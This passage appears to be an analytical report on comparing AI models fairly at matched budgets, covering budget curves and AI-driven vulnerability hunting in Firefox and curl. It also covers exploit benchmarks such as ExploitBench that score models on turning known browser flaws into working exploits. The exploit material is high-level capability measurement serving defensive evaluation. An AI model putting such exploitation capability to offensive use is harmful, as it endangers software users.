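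If a tester spends $30 on each model at its launch price, the newer one benefits from better chips, smaller networks and price competition as well as better training. That comparison is useful to a buyer, but it does not isolate what the new model can do with the same amount of work.

The result of a dollar-matched test also depends on how long the model has been on sale. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a performance level falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium until competitors catch up. A test in launch week could therefore make the new model look worse than the same test six months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the average decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

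When tokens get cheaper, developers can use far more of them, so what they achieve may not get cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete, part of the trend in METR's time horizons comes from higher spending.

### Building a budget curve

A single budget always leaves open what would have happened with a larger or smaller one. A budget curve covers the whole range:

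1. Choose a unit and a generous limit, and run each model several times on every task.
2. Record how much each run had spent when it finished, and whether its answer was correct.
3. For each smaller budget, count a run as a success only if it had already finished correctly. Count every unfinished run as a failure.
4. Plot the success rate against the budget.

Suppose a model makes five runs, each with a limit of 16 million tokens. Three finish correctly, after 2, 5 and 12 million tokens. One gives a wrong answer after 3 million, and one runs out of tokens. The success rate is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 12 million.

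This method gets a whole curve from one set of runs, but it assumes that an agent given a small budget would act like an agent given a large budget and stopped early. METR (2026), in a review of metrics of model ability, notes that this holds only if the agent's actions don't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent with a week may start with a long investigation that would make no sense if it had only an hour. Running the agent separately at each budget and telling it the limit is safer, but takes more runs.

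Liu and Han show how much an imposed cut-off can change the result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed about 83% of 445 software tasks in each of three harnesses. When they counted every run over about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. None of the agents had worked under that limit, and the new ranking only reflects how much text the model normally produced in each harness.

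METR used a curve of this kind to check its comparison of Claude Code with a simpler loop. One worry was that an agent short of tokens might rush to submit its answers just before the limit, causing a late jump in the curve. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly leveled off by 8 million tokens, so METR did the rerun with 32 million tokens mentioned earlier. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

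A curve that is still rising at the limit is therefore a good reason to test a larger budget, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. METR's harness showed the agent how many tokens it had left, and an agent that paces itself may finish close to any limit. METR tested only one model in one harness, so its check doesn't show that 8 million tokens would be enough for a later model.

### Reading two curves

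These made-up curves compare an old model with a new one:

| Budget per task | $1 | $4 | $16 | $64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| New model | 12% | 30% | 40% | 48% |

The vertical gap is the difference in success rate at the same budget, which is 2 points at $16 and 8 points at $64. The horizontal gap is the difference in cost at the same success rate. The new model reaches 40% for $16 and the old one needs $64, so the new model costs a quarter as much at that level. Both descriptions are correct, but "2 points better at $16" and "a quarter of the cost" give very different impressions.

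The curves cross at $4. A firm with many easy tasks and $1 to spend on each should keep the old model, while one with difficult tasks and more to spend on each should switch. There is no horizontal gap to report at 48%, because the old model never reaches that level within the budgets tested.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models simply do the same work with fewer tokens. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 in one simple harness with the same token budgets, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per run depending on the benchmark. They also converted the time and turn limits of published tests into tokens so that they could mark those limits on the models' curves of performance against tokens. The newer models' advantage came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less from using fewer tokens. The new curves are therefore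 not just the old ones moved to the left, and a single figure for token savings would miss most of the improvement.

Average scores can also hide losses on individual tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### One set of runs, two rates of progress

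Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured both gaps for the skill of choosing experiments. On eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, the model under test described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, wrote the programs, ran them and reported the results, so a model could not gain an advantage by being a better programmer. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time.

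Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually with six runs per task, and 24 human experts who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task. They then calculated two multipliers:

- The compute multiplier is the horizontal gap. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.
- The performance multiplier is the vertical gap. It sets a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the expert's final score at 1, and ignores how quickly the model got there.

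The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but a performance multiplier of only 1.14. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. When scores rise slowly with extra experiments, matching even a slightly better result can take many more hours of computing. A reader who sees only "doubling every three months" might wrongly expect the final results to improve that fast.

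The horizontal gap is undefined when one model never reaches the other's score. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each pair of runs at the weaker run's final score and link very old models to recent ones through intermediate reference points. Their estimate that GPT-4 has 0.03 times the expert's efficiency therefore depends on a chain of comparisons and is less direct than the estimate for a model close to human level.

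The 40-hour limit covers the experiments but not the thinking between them. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 on its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 on its highest, though the intervals overlap. The ratio between those two settings is slightly larger than the ratio between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5 when both used the highest setting. Making Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results raised its efficiency by perhaps another 38% and its cost by 53%, but the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

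The humans and models also had unequal budgets in dollars. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a human run cost $9,123 including salary. Taking the best human attempt on each task gives the experts the benefit of several tries, whereas a model's figure is an average over its runs. The comparison does closely match time on the chip, the scarce resource that would matter to a laboratory short of chips.

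### Twenty passes over a thousand files

Effort and coverage matter most when a search has many targets and a low chance of finding each one. Suppose a program has 1,000 files with one bug in each, and an old model has a 2% chance of finding the bug each time it reads a file. After $n$ passes over all the files, the pass@k formula gives the expected number of different bugs found:

$$1000 \times (1 - 0.98^n).$$

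For a new model that is twice as good on a single pass, replace 0.98 with 0.96:

| | 1 pass | 20 passes | 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 2% per file | 20 | 332 | 982 |
| New model, 4% per file | 40 | 558 | 1,000 |

Suppose a company reported 20 bugs last year from one pass with its old model, and reports 558 this year from 20 passes with its new one. Twenty passes with the old model would find over eight times as many bugs as one pass with the new model, so crediting the new model with the whole 28-fold increase would overstate its improvement. With equal effort, the new model finds 2 times as many bugs in one pass, 1.7 times as many in 20, and hardly any more in 200, when few bugs remain. It always needs about half as many passes as the old model to find the same number of bugs. The new model accounts for 20 of the 538 extra bugs if we change the model first, and 226 if we change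 the number of passes first.

The number of bugs found also depends on how the company spreads its effort across files. Twenty passes over 50 of the files take as many attempts as one pass over all 1,000, but find about 17 bugs instead of 20, because some later attempts find the same bugs again.

The calculation holds only if passes are independent and all bugs are equally easy to find, and neither is likely in real software. Suppose instead that the old model has a 20% chance per pass of finding each of 100 easy bugs and no chance of finding the other 900. The first pass still finds 20, but 20 passes find only 99. The fifth pass would add about 8 new bugs, compared with 18 under the original assumption, so a tester can detect this unequal difficulty by counting the new bugs found in each pass.

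This also changes what "twice as good" means. A new model that finds 40 bugs in the first pass might have a 40% chance of finding each of the same 100 easy bugs, in which case 20 passes would find all 100. Or it might have a 20% chance of finding each of 200 bugs, half of which the old model could never find, in which case 20 passes would find about 198. Both cases look the same after one pass, so it takes repeated passes to tell whether the new model finds the same bugs faster or can find bugs the old one couldn't.

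Later passes can also do better than the formula predicts if the harness records what it has tried, because they can then look elsewhere. More passes also produce more reports to sort. In the original example, 20 passes with the old model produce about 400 correct reports, 68 of them duplicates. If each pass also produces 30 false alarms, the engineers must reject 600, so matching machine effort may still leave a large difference in human effort.

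### Equal budgets that favour one side

Giving both models the same small budget can hide the new model's advantage. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones only the new model could have finished. On short security tasks, the leading models' time horizon for 80% success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across a year of model releases was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

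Older models often gain less from a larger budget. AISI says that on security work many of them stopped improving early because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes, whereas models since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Jaffe and Sherburn see a similar pattern in research tasks, where recent progress looked slower when they recalculated their results with fewer hours of computing. A very large budget can also hide differences between models if both solve nearly everything. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations over a wide range of shared budgets.

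A limit on the length of each response can also lower a model's score, even when the total budget is generous. In Liu and Han's experiment, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode did not continue a response that had reached the maximum length, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the maximum increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, although that could be chance. A new model that reasons at greater length than its predecessor could lose points in the same way.

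Work done before a test also counts as effort. Suppose a month of improving prompts and tools adds 6 points to either model's score, and the new model is really 5 points better. If the testers do this work only for the new model, the gap becomes 11 points. If they use a harness that engineers spent a year adapting to the old model, without adapting it to the new one, the old model may come out a point ahead. Either result can occur even when both models use the same number of tokens per task.

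Testers can also inflate a score by trying many prompts on the test tasks and keeping the best. If ten prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. In a fair comparison, both models get the same amount of tuning, in hours and in trial runs, on tasks separate from the test tasks.

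## How much of the 2026 rise in discovered vulnerabilities came from better models?

In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public, found most of them, and vulnerability counts also jumped at other organisations with access to it. Better models almost certainly contributed to the rise, but how much is unknown. Harnesses improved, budgets grew and more people joined the search in the same few months, and nobody has published the runs that would separate these causes.

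### Two searches of Firefox

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unknown flaws in Firefox. They began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, because they could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser. Opus reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, Opus had produced 50 more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each case. They scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports. Over two weeks, Opus found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

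Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla next built its own harness on top of its existing system for fuzzing, which means testing a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs. The harness prompts a model to look for a bug in one part of the code, and the model then writes and runs a test case to check whether the bug is real. Years earlier, Mozilla had asked models such as GPT-4 to find flaws just by reading code, but it gave up because there were too many false alarms.

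The engineers first watched a few runs with Opus 4.6 and adjusted the prompts. Even at this stage, Opus found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, though Mozilla gives no number. The engineers then ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each with one target file. They also connected the harness to the process for handling security bugs, which includes choosing what to look for and where, merging duplicates, ranking the finds and shipping the fixes.

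Mythos arrived after this pipeline was running, and Mozilla says swapping in a new model was trivial. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its two main reasons for the change over these months are that "the models got a lot more capable" and that Mozilla "dramatically improved our techniques for harnessing these models". Mozilla doesn't say how much each contributed.

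### April's 423 fixes

The 271 bugs were part of a larger total, which Mozilla breaks down by source. It splits 111 of the fixes only "roughly" into thirds, so three of these figures are approximate:

| Who or what found the bug | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
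| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos therefore found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or 73%. Opus 4.6 might have found some of those 308 with the same number of runs, so we can't infer from this figure how many would have stayed hidden without Mythos.

Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model had in April, and it may have given most of the machine time to Mythos, so the 308 finds from Mythos and 37 from other models don't establish that Mythos is eight times as good. The other models had also been searching for longer, so some of their finds belong to earlier months. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Mozilla's monthly totals, which show that Firefox averaged about 21 security fixes a month in 2025, then had 25 in January 2026, 61 in February and 76 in March. February and March together had about 94 more fixes than they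 would have had at the 2025 rate. That increase includes the 22 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's search and probably some from Mozilla's own early runs with public models. The rise had therefore begun before Mythos, although April's jump was far larger.

### What changed between 22 and 271

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing system |
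| Effort | Two weeks; tokens and runs per file unpublished | Unpublished |
| Coverage | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, starting with the JavaScript engine | Files and functions that people and automated signals picked out; number unpublished |
| Workflow | Anthropic's researchers sent reports to Mozilla | Mozilla's engineers ran the search and handled the results |
| State of the code | Before the fixes for Opus 4.6's finds | After those fixes |

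The model, the harness, the workflow and the state of the code all changed, and effort and coverage almost certainly did too. It is also unclear which version of the model Mozilla used. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement, which refers to "an early version" of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, with security skills close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that partner organisations received in April. If Mozilla had the early version, the 271 bugs came from a weaker model than the one most people associate with that number.

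Mozilla rated 64% of the first set high-severity and 66% of the second, so a looser standard for what counts as serious doesn't explain the rise. The way of counting matters more. Anthropic's 22 vulnerabilities each have their own entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, and Firefox 150's 316 internal bugs, which include the 271, share three entries. Comparing the two searches by CVE entries would therefore make the older model's search look more productive, by 22 to 3.

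If the harness and the choice of files had been equally good in both searches, a model no better than Opus 4.6 would have needed at least 12 times as many attempts to produce a 12-fold increase. It would have needed even more once later attempts began to repeat earlier finds, as in the earlier example of repeated passes over a thousand files. Mozilla ran its jobs on many machines at once, so it quite possibly made 12 times as many attempts. It may also have chosen better files, because its engineers know where Firefox's old and risky code is.

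The best evidence for the model's own contribution comes from Mozilla, which ran both Opus and Mythos in the same pipeline. It reports that better models improve every stage by finding more potential bugs, writing better test cases to demonstrate them, and explaining the causes and consequences more clearly. The people who made this judgement saw the results first hand, and are unlikely to have mistaken a larger machine budget for a better model. But Mozilla gives no numbers, so we can't tell whether Mythos found twice as many bugs per run as Opus or ten times as many.

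### Bugs that were no longer there to find

The order of the searches worked against Mythos. Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox before Mythos searched it, so Mythos could not be credited with them. Opus 4.6 had also probably found the easier bugs, leaving ones that were harder to find on average.

This bias has a limit. On the older code, Mythos could have found at most the same 271 bugs plus every bug Mozilla had removed in the meantime. Adding the 22 from Anthropic's search would bring the total to 293, an increase of only 8%. Mozilla fixed 137 security bugs from all sources in February and March, so even if Mythos would have found all of them, its total would have been 408, about one and a half times the published figure. Depletion therefore lowers Mythos's Firefox count by a fairly small amount, whereas the differences in effort and coverage could have a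 much larger effect.

If the searches continue, the number of vulnerabilities found each year could fall even as models improve. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can find them all. If he is right, each new model will have fewer bugs left to find.

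### The missing experiment

Mozilla's pipeline would make a much better comparison fairly easy to run:

1. Take a copy of Firefox from before February 2026, with all the bugs still in it.
2. Draw a random sample of files, so that nobody favours the places where Mythos did well.
3. Run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the same version of the pipeline on those files, with the same budget per file and several repeats.
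4. Have engineers confirm the bugs and merge duplicates without knowing which model found them.
5. Plot the number of distinct confirmed bugs against the budget for each model.

This would measure the model's effect in Mozilla's harness. Running both models in Anthropic's original harness as well would show whether that effect depends on the harness. For example, Opus might gain little from Mozilla's harness if it often fails to write a working test case.

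A cheaper version would check how many of the 293 known bugs each model finds, but that would be unfair to Opus, because Mythos found 271 of them and the list is missing bugs that only Opus would find. Testing on old code also risks contamination. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of the flaws in an Anthropic test that used bugs Mozilla had fixed years earlier, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some were in its training data. This worry is small for the 271, since nobody had reported them when Anthropic trained the two models. The harness would still have to block access to the internet, where Mozilla has since published some of the details.

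### Project Glasswing and its budget

Firefox was one case in a much larger programme. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before models like it became widely available. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Both figures will probably grow, because a flaw can take months to appear in public records.

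The sharp rise coincided with the release of Mythos, but it also coincided with the credits. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. OpenAI's own security programme, Daybreak, added to the total spending. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is very capable at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher, but that its advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget is unclear. It thinks the improvement lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. (Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, which is a separate skill that researchers have tested under controlled conditions.)

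Fewer false alarms can matter a great deal when people are the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for the open-source part of Glasswing, as of 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects searched | 281 |
| Possible vulnerabilities that Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged real in that review | 1,726 |
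| Reports sent to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixes accepted into the software | 97 |

Neither the count of 23,019 flaws nor the count of 97 measures the model well. The larger count depends on how long Anthropic ran the search, and the smaller one depends on how quickly maintainers, many of them volunteers, can check a report and write a fix. The share of reviewed flaws judged real, 91%, is a better measure of the model and its harness. But it may not hold for the 21,119 they haven't reviewed, since reviewers may have started with the most serious or most convincing cases. Mozilla could fix 271 bugs in one release because more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A smaller staff would have fixed far fewer with the same model.

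Other evidence suggests that models in general have got better at this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that none of the models the security company Forescout tested in 2026 failed basic vulnerability research tasks, compared with 55% a year earlier. The selection of models may have changed between the two rounds. If the improvement is as broad as it looks, some of the rise at Glasswing's partners is due to better models generally rather than to Mythos in particular.

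### One vulnerability in curl

Sceptics most often cite a result from curl, a data-transfer tool used in phones, cars, televisions and servers. On 6 May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. Someone else had run the scan because Stenberg never got the access he had signed up for.

The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". curl's security team spent some hours on them and agreed with one, which it rated low-severity (Stenberg 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or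 more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had, and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing".

Depletion matters far more here than in Firefox. The earlier tools searched code full of bugs that no AI had looked for, while Mythos searched for what they had missed. On the older code, Mythos might have found only the one vulnerability it reported, or it might also have found all of the dozen or so that the other tools found. Stenberg acknowledges that the first tools had "many more and easier bugs to find". The comparison between one and a dozen is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better.

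Epoch AI draws a different conclusion from the same scan, that earlier AI tools seem to have found all the vulnerabilities that Mythos would otherwise have found. That may be true of this particular scan, but the code still contained plenty of flaws:

- By late May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project.
- That release fixed 18, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, including one that had been in the code since 2001.
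- In Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, the October release was due to fix 22 more.
- By November, the project had confirmed 81 for the year. In its whole history up to May it had published 188.

Some of these flaws may have been introduced after the May scan, but the one from 2001 was already there. That single scan found one vulnerability, and many people using various models and harnesses then found dozens. Stenberg says AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received over a few months. The low count in May could therefore reflect a short scan or a harness poorly suited to curl, as well as the removal of easy bugs. Nobody has published the scan's cost or number of runs, so its result is weak evidence for or against Mythos.

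A later scan shows that the count also depends on how maintainers judge the reports. On 5 November, a free Anthropic service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all low-severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last report suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. But curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, because maintainers were overwhelmed by reports of problems that would almost never occur in practice. Under May's standard, the team might have confirmed more. Stenberg also doesn't know exactly which model the service uses, so we can't tell from the two scans whether Anthropic's models improved between May and November.

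### Small models and flaws that someone has already found

AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, took a more direct approach by testing whether small, cheap models could find the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos. If they could, the company argued, finding those flaws must depend mostly on the harness. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight such models, without tools and in a single call.

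All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that activates only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. One small model identified the whole problem and a second identified most of it, but others missed it, including one that classified the code as robust.

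Fort, AISLE's founder, concludes that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model. But the tests gave each model the flawed function, often with a hint about what to consider. Recognising a flaw in one function is much easier than finding it among the many thousands in an operating system. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully independent search.

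False alarms are a large part of the difference. After a reader raised the issue, AISLE tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD function. Of the six models tested three times each, only one labeled the code safe every time, and three labeled it flawed every time. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. A model that detects all 10 but also flags 5% of the sound functions would produce about 500 false alarms. It would still get a perfect score on a test containing only flawed functions.

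*Needles and haystacks*, from Semgrep, another security company, made the task harder by giving models the whole file that contained the flaw. It tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with eight runs each. No run was completely correct on the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, identifying the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding in only one. This weakens the claim that any model would suffice, although eight runs is a small number. A model with a 31% chance of success per run would still fail all eight about 5% of the time, and a real search can make many more attempts.

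However, Fort's argument is right for some flaws. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a July case in which an autonomous agent failed to find a flaw in almost 12 hours, using 60 million tokens, and leading models found it only some of the time. A local model found it every time in a simple harness that went through the code file by file, using 120 million tokens. Almost every model identified the flaw once the review reached the right file. When a flaw is easy to recognise but hard to locate, a cheap model that reads every file can outperform a better model that has to choose which files to read.

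Other people have also reproduced Mythos's finds with public models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on cases that developers had already patched, and APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) credits the harness that manages the models. These results show that other models can also recognise such flaws. They don't show that the older models would have found the flaws first, because the researchers already knew which projects contained a flaw and could tell when a model had found it. A list of Mythos's successes also doesn't show how often each model succeeds per dollar, or which flaws Mythos misses. Measuring that requires a search in which nobody knows beforehand where the flaws are.

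### Three models with one find in common

In November 2026 Echo, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, published the results of such a search. It ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three widely used software projects, with the same harness and checking process. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings. Removing repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and code that an attacker could not reach left 121 distinct potential issues. All three models found one of these issues, exactly two models found each of 20 others, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

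These figures come from Mitchell's press report, not Echo's own publication, and Echo has a commercial interest in showing that finding and fixing flaws takes more than one model. The result is still relevant to Firefox because it shows that a model can find flaws an earlier search missed without being better than the model used in that search. Mythos had the most findings that passed the checks, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one of the three projects, and GLM-5.3 found valid issues that both of the others missed.

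Echo concludes that different models lead people to different weaknesses. But the small overlap could have a simpler explanation. Suppose the projects contain 287 issues that are all equally hard to find, and that each search has a one-in-six chance of finding each issue. Three independent searches would then be expected to give:

| | Expected from chance | Echo's result |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found by one search | 100 | 100 |
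| Issues found by two | 20 | 20 |
| Issues found by all three | 1.3 | 1 |

I chose these two values to fit the first two rows, but they also predict the third. Three runs of a single model could produce this pattern. To show that the models look in different places, Echo would need to run each one several times and check that runs of the same model overlap more than runs of different models do. Mitchell's report doesn't mention any repeated runs.

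Effort was also unequal, at least in dollars. The search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so one Mythos search cost as much as 13 GLM searches. Those 13 searches might have found more issues than the one with Mythos, but they would also have produced more reports to check, and Echo found GLM the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit.

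Changing how agents divide up the work can also uncover new flaws. In August, PentesterLab summarised an experiment in which Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects. Agents that shared a forum and chose among themselves where to look found many flaws that agents with fixed assignments missed, and the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

Some of the 271 bugs that Mythos found in Firefox may likewise have come from searching again in a different way, rather than from a better model. Mozilla could estimate how many by running Opus 4.6 for another full round on the same code, with the finished pipeline and the budget that Mythos had. If that round found 20 new bugs, most of the 271 would be attributable to Mythos. If it found 150, much of the total would be attributable to the harness and the extra effort.

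## What do controlled security tests show about successive models?

Exploiting a flaw is much easier to test fairly than finding one. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't, such as handing over a protected file. To compare two models, a tester can give both the same flaws, software and budget, and a program can check whether each attempt got the file. A search for unknown flaws, as in the Firefox and curl cases, has no fixed targets, and people have to judge whether each report is real.

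### Fifty crashes in Firefox

Anthropic built one such test from its first search for flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found some in Firefox 147 but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card for Mythos Preview (the report Anthropic published with the model), each model tested gets the same 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 found, and has to use them to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The prompt gives one category as a starting point, but the model can move on to the others. Each model gets five attempts per category, or 250 in all. A full exploit scores 1 and partial control of the program scores 0.5.

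The table lists the models in order of release. The figures for the first three come from *Firefox 147*, a web page that gives the values in Anthropic's charts. The rest come from Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Full exploit | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% |
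| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | at least 98.0% |

Extra attempts could hardly explain the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. By the pass@k formula, Opus 4.6 would need about 160 attempts to have the same chance of at least one full exploit as Mythos Preview has in a single attempt. This estimate is rough because it depends on only two successes, and the data are consistent with anything from about 45 to 1,300 attempts. Opus 4.8 would need about 14. Since a program can recognise a successful exploit, the extra attempts would take machine time but little human checking.

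Almost every successful run among the 250 attempts used the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from, so Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs. Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6's fell to about zero, reducing Mythos Preview's lead from about 72 points to about 4. More attempts at the same crashes would make the 72-point figure more precise, but wouldn't show how well it applies to other flaws.

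The results for partial control are better evidence of Mythos Preview's general skill. Without the two bugs, it still achieved at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 4.4% to 12.0% when the bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as promising and wasted its attempts on them. Apparently, a model can score lower because it recognises the best targets but can't yet exploit them.

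The test also provides little evidence about attacks on an ordinary copy of Firefox, because it runs only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally confines a compromised page or the browser's other defences. Opus 4.6 found the flaws used in the test, which doesn't obviously favour any model at exploiting them, because every model is given the crashes. But the test leaves out flaws that only a stronger model would find, and those might be harder or easier to exploit. The flaws it uses have also been public since Mozilla fixed them, so the newest models' training data may describe them.

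Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee equal effort either, since some models work longer before they stop. For the comparison with Mythos Preview, Anthropic turned extended thinking off for every model and gave each one a separate tool for noting down its reasoning. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't include a token limit.

### Reminders to keep trying

ExploitBench comes closer to the crossed design described earlier. It tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with standard protections switched on. A model can earn up to 16 flags per attempt, for steps ranging from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. Anthropic ran two versions of the test using the benchmark's own harness, with a limit of 300 turns. In the plain version, the model can stop at any time. In the other, the harness prompts it to keep trying if it stops early.

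Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and its results for Mythos 5.1 fill all four cells, in average flags per attempt:

| | Plain | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 9.62 | 10.14 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 11.80 | 12.61 |

Changing both the model and the reminders adds 2.99 flags. The model accounts for 2.18 to 2.47 of these, depending on which change comes first, and the reminders account for the remaining 0.52 to 0.81. The interaction is only 0.29 flags, so we can reasonably credit the model with roughly three quarters to four fifths of the gain. However, the reminders are a small change to the harness, and they work partly by increasing effort. A harness with new tools could matter more.

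Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 belong to different product lines, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are a better pair for comparing one generation with the next. With reminders, the average rose from 5.56 flags to 10.14. The number of full exploits in 410 runs, with and without reminders, rose from 2 to 99. The same improvement would look very different if reported as "almost twice as many flags" or as "50 times as many exploits". Mythos 5 produced 132 full exploits and Mythos 5.1 produced 222.

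ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 flaws, shows that the gap between two models can depend on the time allowed. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours per flaw but fell behind with six. In Anthropic's runs, the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw, so changing the model also changes the grader, which weakens an otherwise well-controlled comparison.

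### Simulated networks at a fixed token budget

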